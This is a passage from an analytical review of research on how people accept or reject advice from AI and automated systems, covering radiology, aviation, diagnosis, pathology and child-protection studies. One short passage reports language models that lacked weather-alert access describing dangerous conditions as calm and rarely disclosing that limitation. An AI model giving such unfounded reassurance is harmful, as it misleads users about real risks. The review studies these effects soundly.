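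Participants' predictions were on average about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's. The advantage was about $17,500 with no reminder, $15,600 with the single reminder and $20,200 with constant reminders. Neither kind of reminder made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall.

The single reminder slightly increased errors among people who had spent less time browsing homes for sale, but constant reminders did not. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single reminder made these people trust the model less without showing them how to use it better.

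Constant reminders made the more experienced participants more likely to combine the model's prediction with the facts it lacked. One started from the model's price, assumed that it treated the missing facts as average, and adjusted the price where the house was better or worse than average. Without the reminders, these participants relied less on the model, and some ignored it because it lacked information.

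All three groups had only eight facts to consider and saw the true price after each practice house. They all learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating, so the reminders may have added little. Reminders might help more in a job like the hotline worker's, with hundreds of facts and little feedback, but the experiment did not test this.

### New facts, repeated facts and stereotypes

A fact that a system did not observe should change its prediction only to the extent that the system could not infer it from other data. Including the materials rating made the house price model 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and the number of bathrooms added another 4.6. The type of heating added only 0.8 points, although heating by itself predicts price well, because the model's other data already contained most of the same information.

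Suppose houses with old-fashioned heating sell for $20,000 less than others, mainly because they are older. The model's inputs include the year each house was built, so its estimate is already $18,000 lower. Someone who notices the heating should take off only another $2,000. If she takes off $20,000, she counts the age of the house twice, which is the same kind of error the radiologists made with the AI's readings.

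Holstein and colleagues saw no double counting, but their experiment was a weak test of it because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating. They could still measure how much heating overlapped with the other facts, by training the model with and without it. Nobody can measure that overlap for the hesitation in a caller's voice if no dataset records it.

When a system leaves out a fact that the person using it does not know either, the person may fill the gap with a stereotype. In NIST's example, authorities judge a suspect by neighbourhood. Suppose 2 per cent of the people in one neighbourhood have committed a burglary, compared with 1 per cent in another. Someone from the first neighbourhood is twice as likely to have committed one, but 98 of every 100 people there have not. An officer who treats the address as strong evidence is using a belief about the neighbours in place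 of missing facts about the suspect.

Someone who considers a person's neighbourhood alongside a risk score based on past arrests may count the neighbourhood twice. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, so the score may already be higher for people who live in those areas.

The caller's news about the grandmother is a fact about this family that the tool lacks. The family's long history with the agency is also a fact, but the score already includes it. A belief that parents on that street neglect their children is a stereotype. A general reminder that the tool "does not know the family's circumstances" could encourage the hotline worker to use all three. Holstein and colleagues see a similar risk in medicine, where a doctor may judge a patient's emotional state less accurately if they come from different backgrounds. Reminding the doctor to consider the patient's emotional state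 could then make existing biases worse.

### Mammograms without a computer mark

People also have to decide what it means when a system shows nothing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied a tool that marked possible signs of cancer on breast X-rays. Its developers meant the marks to draw attention to signs a reader might overlook. They did not intend an unmarked X-ray to count as a negative result.

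Twenty British film readers, the specialists who check these X-rays, used the tool on 60 cases and decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed 20 of these cancers. It put no marks on nine of the missed cases and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. All the readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time.

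The readers recalled only 52 per cent of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were unusually difficult, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 per cent without the tool. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Type of case | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
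| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. Among the rest, readers recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54 per cent without it.

The tool may not account for all of this 21-percentage-point difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with the tool also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points. That difference was not statistically significant, but this group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, the missing marks would account for about 12 of the 21 points.

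The missing marks may have led readers to search unmarked X-rays less carefully, or to dismiss something suspicious they had noticed because the tool had not marked it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud, and found support for the second explanation. Some readers used the absence of a mark as evidence against a recall. The researchers found no direct evidence that readers searched less carefully, though they considered it plausible.

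### When silence is evidence

The readers were not wrong to treat a missing mark as evidence. Its strength is a likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio of silence = share of cases with the problem that get no flag ÷ share of cases without the problem that get no flag*

Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the tool marks the X-rays of 9 of them and of 690 of the 990 healthy women. It leaves 10 per cent of the cancers and about 30 per cent of the healthy cases unmarked, so a missing mark cuts the odds of cancer to about a third. Only 1 of the 301 women with unmarked X-rays has cancer, compared with 1 in 100 overall. A missing mark is more informative than a mark, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3 because the tool marks most healthy women too.

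This evidence can still be too weak to settle a case. If a reader thinks a shadow has a 30 per cent chance of being cancer, multiplying the odds by one third lowers that chance to about 12 per cent, and she should probably still recall the woman.

The ratio may also differ for the kind of shadow she is looking at. If the tool fails to mark half of all faint cancers and half of the harmless shadows that resemble them, the ratio is 1, and the missing mark should not change her estimate of whether the shadow is cancer. In the earlier trial, the tool made more mistakes on the cases that readers found difficult, so a missing mark was less reliable in the cases where they were most likely to want help.

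In the trial, however, readers had good reason to be reassured when the tool left an X-ray unmarked. A third of the cases were cancers, but each set of 60 contained only 1 or 2 unmarked cancers, compared with 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases. Among healthy women with unmarked X-rays, the share that readers called back was also 6 percentage points lower when they had the tool. In the later experiment, half of all cases and a third of the unmarked ones were cancers, so a missing mark was still evidence against cancer, but weaker evidence than in the trial.

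For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers could or should ignore the absence of a mark. They suggest giving readers a procedure for weighing it correctly.

### Silence and all-clears from current systems

Newer medical systems often state that an image is normal, so researchers can test how people respond to an explicit all-clear. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists chest X-rays with results supposedly from an AI. Four of the X-rays showed cancer but were labelled "normal". The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7 per cent of these cancers without the AI results and between 21 and 33 per cent with them, depending on how the results were presented. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each figure comes from 20 decisions.

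In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists, working in pairs, assessed the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They did so first without a commercial AI system, then with it at least six weeks later. They detected 81 per cent of the cancers without the AI and 75 per cent with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed. They also cleared 86 per cent of the healthy women, up from 67 per cent.

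The AI mostly led the radiologists to dismiss suspicions. Across the two reading positions, they changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and 6 from negative to positive. About two thirds of the changes to negative were correct. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer. Half of the women in this study had cancer, so about a quarter of those the AI cleared had it, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

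People do not always defer to an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists checked a first reading from either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (81 per cent) than with a colleague (85 per cent), because the AI's first readings raised more false alarms.

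Outside medicine, a list of problems can also draw attention away from what it omits. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review short programs with planted faults. When developers started from a ChatGPT review, they concentrated on the lines it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This resembles the explanation that Alberdi and colleagues could not confirm, that people search less carefully where the computer has marked nothing.

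Labels on AI-generated images create a similar gap, because readers have to decide what a missing label means. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with images. Labeling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, but more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabeled, human-made images. A label shows how an image was made, so its absence is no evidence that the claim is true. Earlier research found the same pattern with misinformation warnings. People trusted posts without a warning more because they assumed someone had checked them.

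If a system doesn't mention a problem, that is not evidence that there is none unless the system checked. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), language models without access to official weather alerts described conditions as calm or free of threat in 38 per cent of cases in which an alert was active. The experiment did not measure whether people believed the models, but a user could easily assume that the model had checked for alerts.

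Instructing the model to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help. It disclosed this in only 12 of 69 responses, and 31 still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. Access to real alerts eliminated the false reassurance, but one version of the assistant with access also raised alarms on quiet days.

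## When do people accept wrong advice or reject right advice?

Research on how people respond to computer errors began in aviation. By the 1990s, cockpit computers calculated routes, monitored systems for faults and gave pilots instructions. Airlines and regulators had promoted them as a way to reduce human error, and psychologists wanted to know whether crews would still watch the instruments themselves.

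### The flight simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to fly a simple simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, and said that the gauges and map were always right.

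*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study with 100 events in which some students had an aid and others did not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. These are omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), which are commission errors. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no comparison for this figure.

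On average, the students estimated that 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, which shows that a survey of trust can be a poor predictor of reliance.

Even so, the aid improved their performance overall.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
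| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses from using the aid and lost about 6. If these rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation weights all events equally, but in a real cockpit, missing an engine fire is much worse than reporting a position late.

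Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer gave a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

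### Why people stop checking

Skitka suggested several reasons to Aviation Today. People avoid mental effort, and they try less hard when they share a task, even with a machine. They may also defer to a computer as an authority. In the simulator experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained these errors by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks to do at once give less attention to the ones a machine seems to be handling. The joystick in the simulator needed constant attention, while the gauges were usually in their normal range and the aid usually signaled when they were not. Each time a student neglected the gauges and nothing went wrong, she had more reason to neglect them again. Parasuraman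 and Manzey argued that a person can look straight at a gauge that contradicts the computer without taking in what it shows.

On this account, omission and commission errors have the same cause, because a person who does not check the gauges will miss both an unannounced event and the evidence against a wrong instruction. The account does not cover every case, since some mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' research noticed a suspicious area but dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. These readers had paid attention but gave the missing mark too much weight.

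### Physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

A physician who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis has to check an argument, which is harder than glancing at a gauge, as a student could to check the aid. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who should have been well prepared, since all had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

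Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. One group of 22 received the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used the recommendations, although they didn't have to.

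According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the main score gave physicians points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
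| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score. The averages include the three vignettes without planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the vignettes that contained them, the drop there was about 28 points. It was probably larger among the physicians who read the recommendations.

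Everyone in the trial had completed the training, so the results show that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the training helped. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard with 72 physicians.

### Would any wrong advice have the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have lowered the scores. A textbook or a colleague can also mislead a physician. Both groups in the trial had recommendations from GPT-4o, and only their accuracy differed. The trial therefore shows that wrong recommendations led to worse diagnoses than right ones, but not that physicians believed the wrong ones because they came from a machine.

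To test whether the source of the advice matters, researchers could give another group of physicians the same flawed recommendations but say that a human specialist wrote them. A larger drop in scores when the advice was attributed to an AI would show that it does, while an equal drop would show that the physicians were vulnerable to plausible advice from either source. Researchers would also need a group with no recommendations, because GPT-4o's correct recommendations may have raised the first group's scores. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore be help that the second group did not receive.

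*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated diagnostic task with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers the evidence that relying on AI harms performance in clinical work generally to be preliminary. Each finding rests on one study or on studies with weak designs, so the size and duration of the harm remain unknown.

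Researchers outside medicine have compared the same advice from human and automated sources, and their results support Zwaan and colleagues' objection. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

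The right remedy depends on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they defer to computers in particular, teaching them about AI addresses the cause. But if they accept any well-written advice, AI mainly increases how much of it they receive, and they need to learn to check advice from any source.

### Does it matter how hard it is to correct an error?

People may also accept wrong output because rejecting it creates work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) tested this in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a greenhouse gas figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

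To reject a figure, half of the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. This extra step made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference was not significant in a statistical model that accounted for workers' characteristics and the time they took.

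Beck and colleagues say the extra step of supplying a correction reduces engagement, but the results fit another explanation equally well. People who have to correct the output may reject it only when they are fairly sure it is wrong. Whether this higher threshold helps depends on how often the output is wrong.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes rejected more of the AI's figures, both right and wrong. They were more accurate overall, because they caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying.

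### What changes when a system is rarely wrong?

The sceptical workers had an advantage they might not have with a more accurate system, because four of the seven figures on which the researchers scored each person were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for someone who accepted every figure.

Suppose a sceptic catches 75 per cent of wrong figures but also rejects 30 per cent of right ones. An enthusiast catches 60 per cent of wrong figures and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. Their accuracy depends on the system they are checking:

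| Share of figures that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 73% | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 79% |

The sceptic does better in the experiment and worse with the more accurate system, although neither has changed how they judge a figure.

The same problem affects Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which half of the second group's recommendations contained planted errors. Few people would keep using a product that was wrong so often. Such experiments may greatly overstate the total harm, because a system that rarely errs gives people fewer wrong answers to accept. But they may also understate how likely people are to accept each wrong answer, because people are likely to check a reliable system less. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when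 its accuracy varied.

People who score worse on a measure of over-reliance can still make far fewer wrong decisions if their system is wrong less often. If one group uses a system that is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases and accepts 30 per cent of its errors, it makes 150 wrong decisions. If a second group uses a system that is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases and accepts 80 per cent of its errors, it makes 16. The second group may also be behaving sensibly, because someone who can't easily check a system that is right 98 per cent of the time will usually do best to follow it.

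An experiment with planted errors is therefore better evidence of whether people can recognise a wrong answer than of how often they will act on one at work.

### Anchoring among pathologists

When advice is a number, people can move part of the way towards it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI. The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not plant its errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

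On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth when they used the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's estimates an anchoring effect.

However, the weights alone do not show a bias. If two advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is halfway between theirs, and the experts came fairly close to that. The experts also moved their estimates towards the AI's when it was wrong, although by less, which is better evidence of a problem. But they could only have avoided this if something in the image had shown that the AI was wrong.

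The researchers also looked at a threshold that matters for treatment: one type of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells and can miss a mutation if there are fewer. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 per cent), an expert was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone but followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. In 29 assessments, the advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

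The AI could improve estimates on average and still move more of them to the wrong side of the decision threshold than to the right side, because most changes do not cross it. Moving from 60 to 50 per cent when the true value is 45 greatly improves the estimate but does not change the sequencing decision. Moving from 27 to 24 per cent when the true value is 26 barely changes the error but reverses the decision.

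Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI later, and the experiment had no second round without it. Pathologists' estimates for this task are known to vary, so an expert who estimated 27 per cent for a sample might estimate 24 per cent two weeks later.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known study of people rejecting right advice is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its experiments, people could tie their pay to forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. Seeing the model's forecasts and how accurate they were beforehand made people less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

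*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. Participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise it. They moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.45 from this research, compared with a typical weight of roughly 0.30 for advice from other people.

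The two sets of experiments are compatible because they put people in different situations. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes and had to choose one forecaster. Those in Logg and colleagues' experiments usually hadn't seen any mistakes and could combine the advice with their own estimate. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

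People can also prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still rely on it too little. Suppose a woman's first estimate is 30, and an algorithm that is nearly always right gives 70. If she gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45, her final estimate is 48. That is more weight than she would give most people, but her estimate is still about 22 away from the likely answer. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI less weight than their own judgment, although few called it inaccurate.

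### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both errors in one task. The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. They had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

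The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. Members of the public did not switch despite right advice in 45.1 per cent of trials, and cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

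Each percentage is a share of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI gave the other kind of advice. The 45 per cent also seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their count is 1,592, close to the expected number of trials with AI advice of any kind. That number is about 1,560, given 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. For the cadets, the count is 516, and the same calculation gives about 524.

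We can make a rough correction if we assume that the AI was right in exactly half of these trials and that people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the public got 52 per cent right and the cadets 77 per cent.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of all trials (reported) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, out of all trials (reported) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
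| Switched to wrong AI advice, when the first answer was right (estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Kept a wrong first answer, when the AI was right (estimate) | 80% | 51% |

The estimates depend on these assumptions, and first answers may have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice. The estimates still support the main conclusion, since people in both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they also suggest that the cadets may have made both errors less often than the public, while Kahn and colleagues report a difference in only one.

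Calling the rejections "algorithm aversion" is also questionable, because people changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI. The rates were 11.1 and 12.1 per cent among the public, and 6.1 and 6.5 per cent among cadets, and neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whoever gave the advice. Like the Dutch experiment, this suggests that the source matters less than the terms "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" imply. However, differences between the types of advice were statistically significant in the full public sample of about 9,000 people.

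Cadets switched more often when their adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it because the groups also differed in nationality, sex and skill at the task, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public.

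### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Whether people follow a system's output can also depend on whom the output is about. Selective adherence means following output only when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief, and an average rate of reliance can hide it completely.

Suppose a hotline worker believes that parents in one neighbourhood neglect their children. She sees 100 high scores and 100 low scores for families there, and the same numbers for families elsewhere. In the first neighbourhood, she follows 80 of the high scores and 60 of the low ones. Elsewhere, she follows 60 of the high scores and 80 of the low ones. She follows 70 per cent of the scores in each group, but she investigates 120 families in the first neighbourhood (80 with high scores and 40 with low ones) and only 80 elsewhere, despite the identical scores.

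Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for selective adherence in two further experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. The effect was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Selective adherence did not appear in the second experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a national scandal shortly before the experiment had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. In the scandal, which concerned childcare benefits, the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public. The participants may also have behaved more carefully in a study than they would at work.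 Across all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than the human expert.

People also tend to prefer advice that agrees with their existing view of a case, which is a related but more defensible habit. The child welfare workers in Douglas County readily accepted scores that matched their opinion and looked for faults in those that did not. Their opinion came from evidence about the family, so they could reasonably keep it when a score was only weak evidence against it. The preference becomes a bias when a person gives less weight to a score that disagrees with her than to an equally informative score that agrees.

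### What makes each error more likely?

People are less likely to notice wrong output when it is harder to check. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors when recognising them required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. The same lack of knowledge caused people to reject correct output. To see that one figure was correct, workers had to know two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21 per cent judged it correctly.

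Expertise makes checking easier. Sánchez's review reports a mammography experiment in which AI suggestions were sometimes wrong. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent, so even the very experienced were wrong more often than right. Among the pathology experts, each step up between four bands of experience reduced reliance by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with more than 15 years' experience would therefore be 0.18 less reliant than someone with less than five, although only two participants were in the lowest band.

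Experts can also rely on a system too little. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Resisting advice helps an expert only if her judgment is better than the system's or she can tell when the system is wrong.

Self-confidence has a similar double effect, because confident people are harder to persuade, whether the advice is right or wrong. The pathology experts relied slightly less on the AI for images they had been confident about when working alone, though this result was borderline. They relied on it more when they were confident in their final, AI-assisted estimate. Rosbach and colleagues say that confidence may increase dependence on the AI, but the causation could also run the other way, since people probably feel more certain when they see that an AI agrees with them.

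Studies disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less when time is short. When Rosbach and colleagues imposed a ten-second countdown on half of the images, the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing the AI's advice in 19 of 280 cases, both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference may be chance. Relying more on the AI may have been sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

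Seeing a system make mistakes can reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead people to abandon a system that performs better than they do, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The students in the flight simulator who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors. But when Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three figures workers saw were right or wrong, both groups accepted later errors at about the same rate.

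One likely reason for the difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned how accurate the forecasts were, while Beck and colleagues' workers had to spot the errors themselves. A worker who accepted the first three wrong figures did not know they were wrong, so she had no reason to trust the AI less.

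## Do professionals decide better with these systems at work?

People can make all of these errors and still decide better with a system than without one, as the students in the flight simulator did. To find out whether professionals gain overall, researchers have to compare whole sets of decisions and, ideally, their outcomes. They have done this often in laboratories but rarely in agencies and courts.

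### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. The paper compared results across different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results). If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

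People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). If only measured performance mattered, giving the whole task to the better performer would have worked better on average. This is a demanding standard, because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, whereas an organisation would have to know beforehand.

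The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (0.46), but when the AI did, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks and produced both patterns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
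| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possibility is that people and the AI made more similar mistakes about reviews than about birds, which would leave them less to correct in each other's work.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better performer (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did slightly better (0.19). This gain was not statistically significant, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision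 and the person then chooses between them.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison (Hedges' *g*) | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
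|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second figure for generative AI rests on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. There is also no clear trend over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis showed no overall loss or gain for studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The new analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used older models than today's.

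These averages may underestimate what people can do with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition with such feedback. Among experiments that showed people an explanation of the AI's output, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone without feedback (−0.31) and tended to do better with it (0.30). But no study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

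### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence of a benefit at work comes from a large county in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 reports of abuse or neglect. The tool, like the one in Douglas County, scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years, without using the new report. The score depended mainly on the family's past contact with child protection agencies, and workers could already look up nearly all the information it used.

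Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. They read each new report aloud, checked whether a score was available, and talked until they agreed whether to send an investigator. The software showed scores for a random half of households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

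Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure the children's later wellbeing. They built a "harm index" from six types of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The *p*-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score | *p*-value |
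|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for injury, per child | 0.17 | 0.13 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

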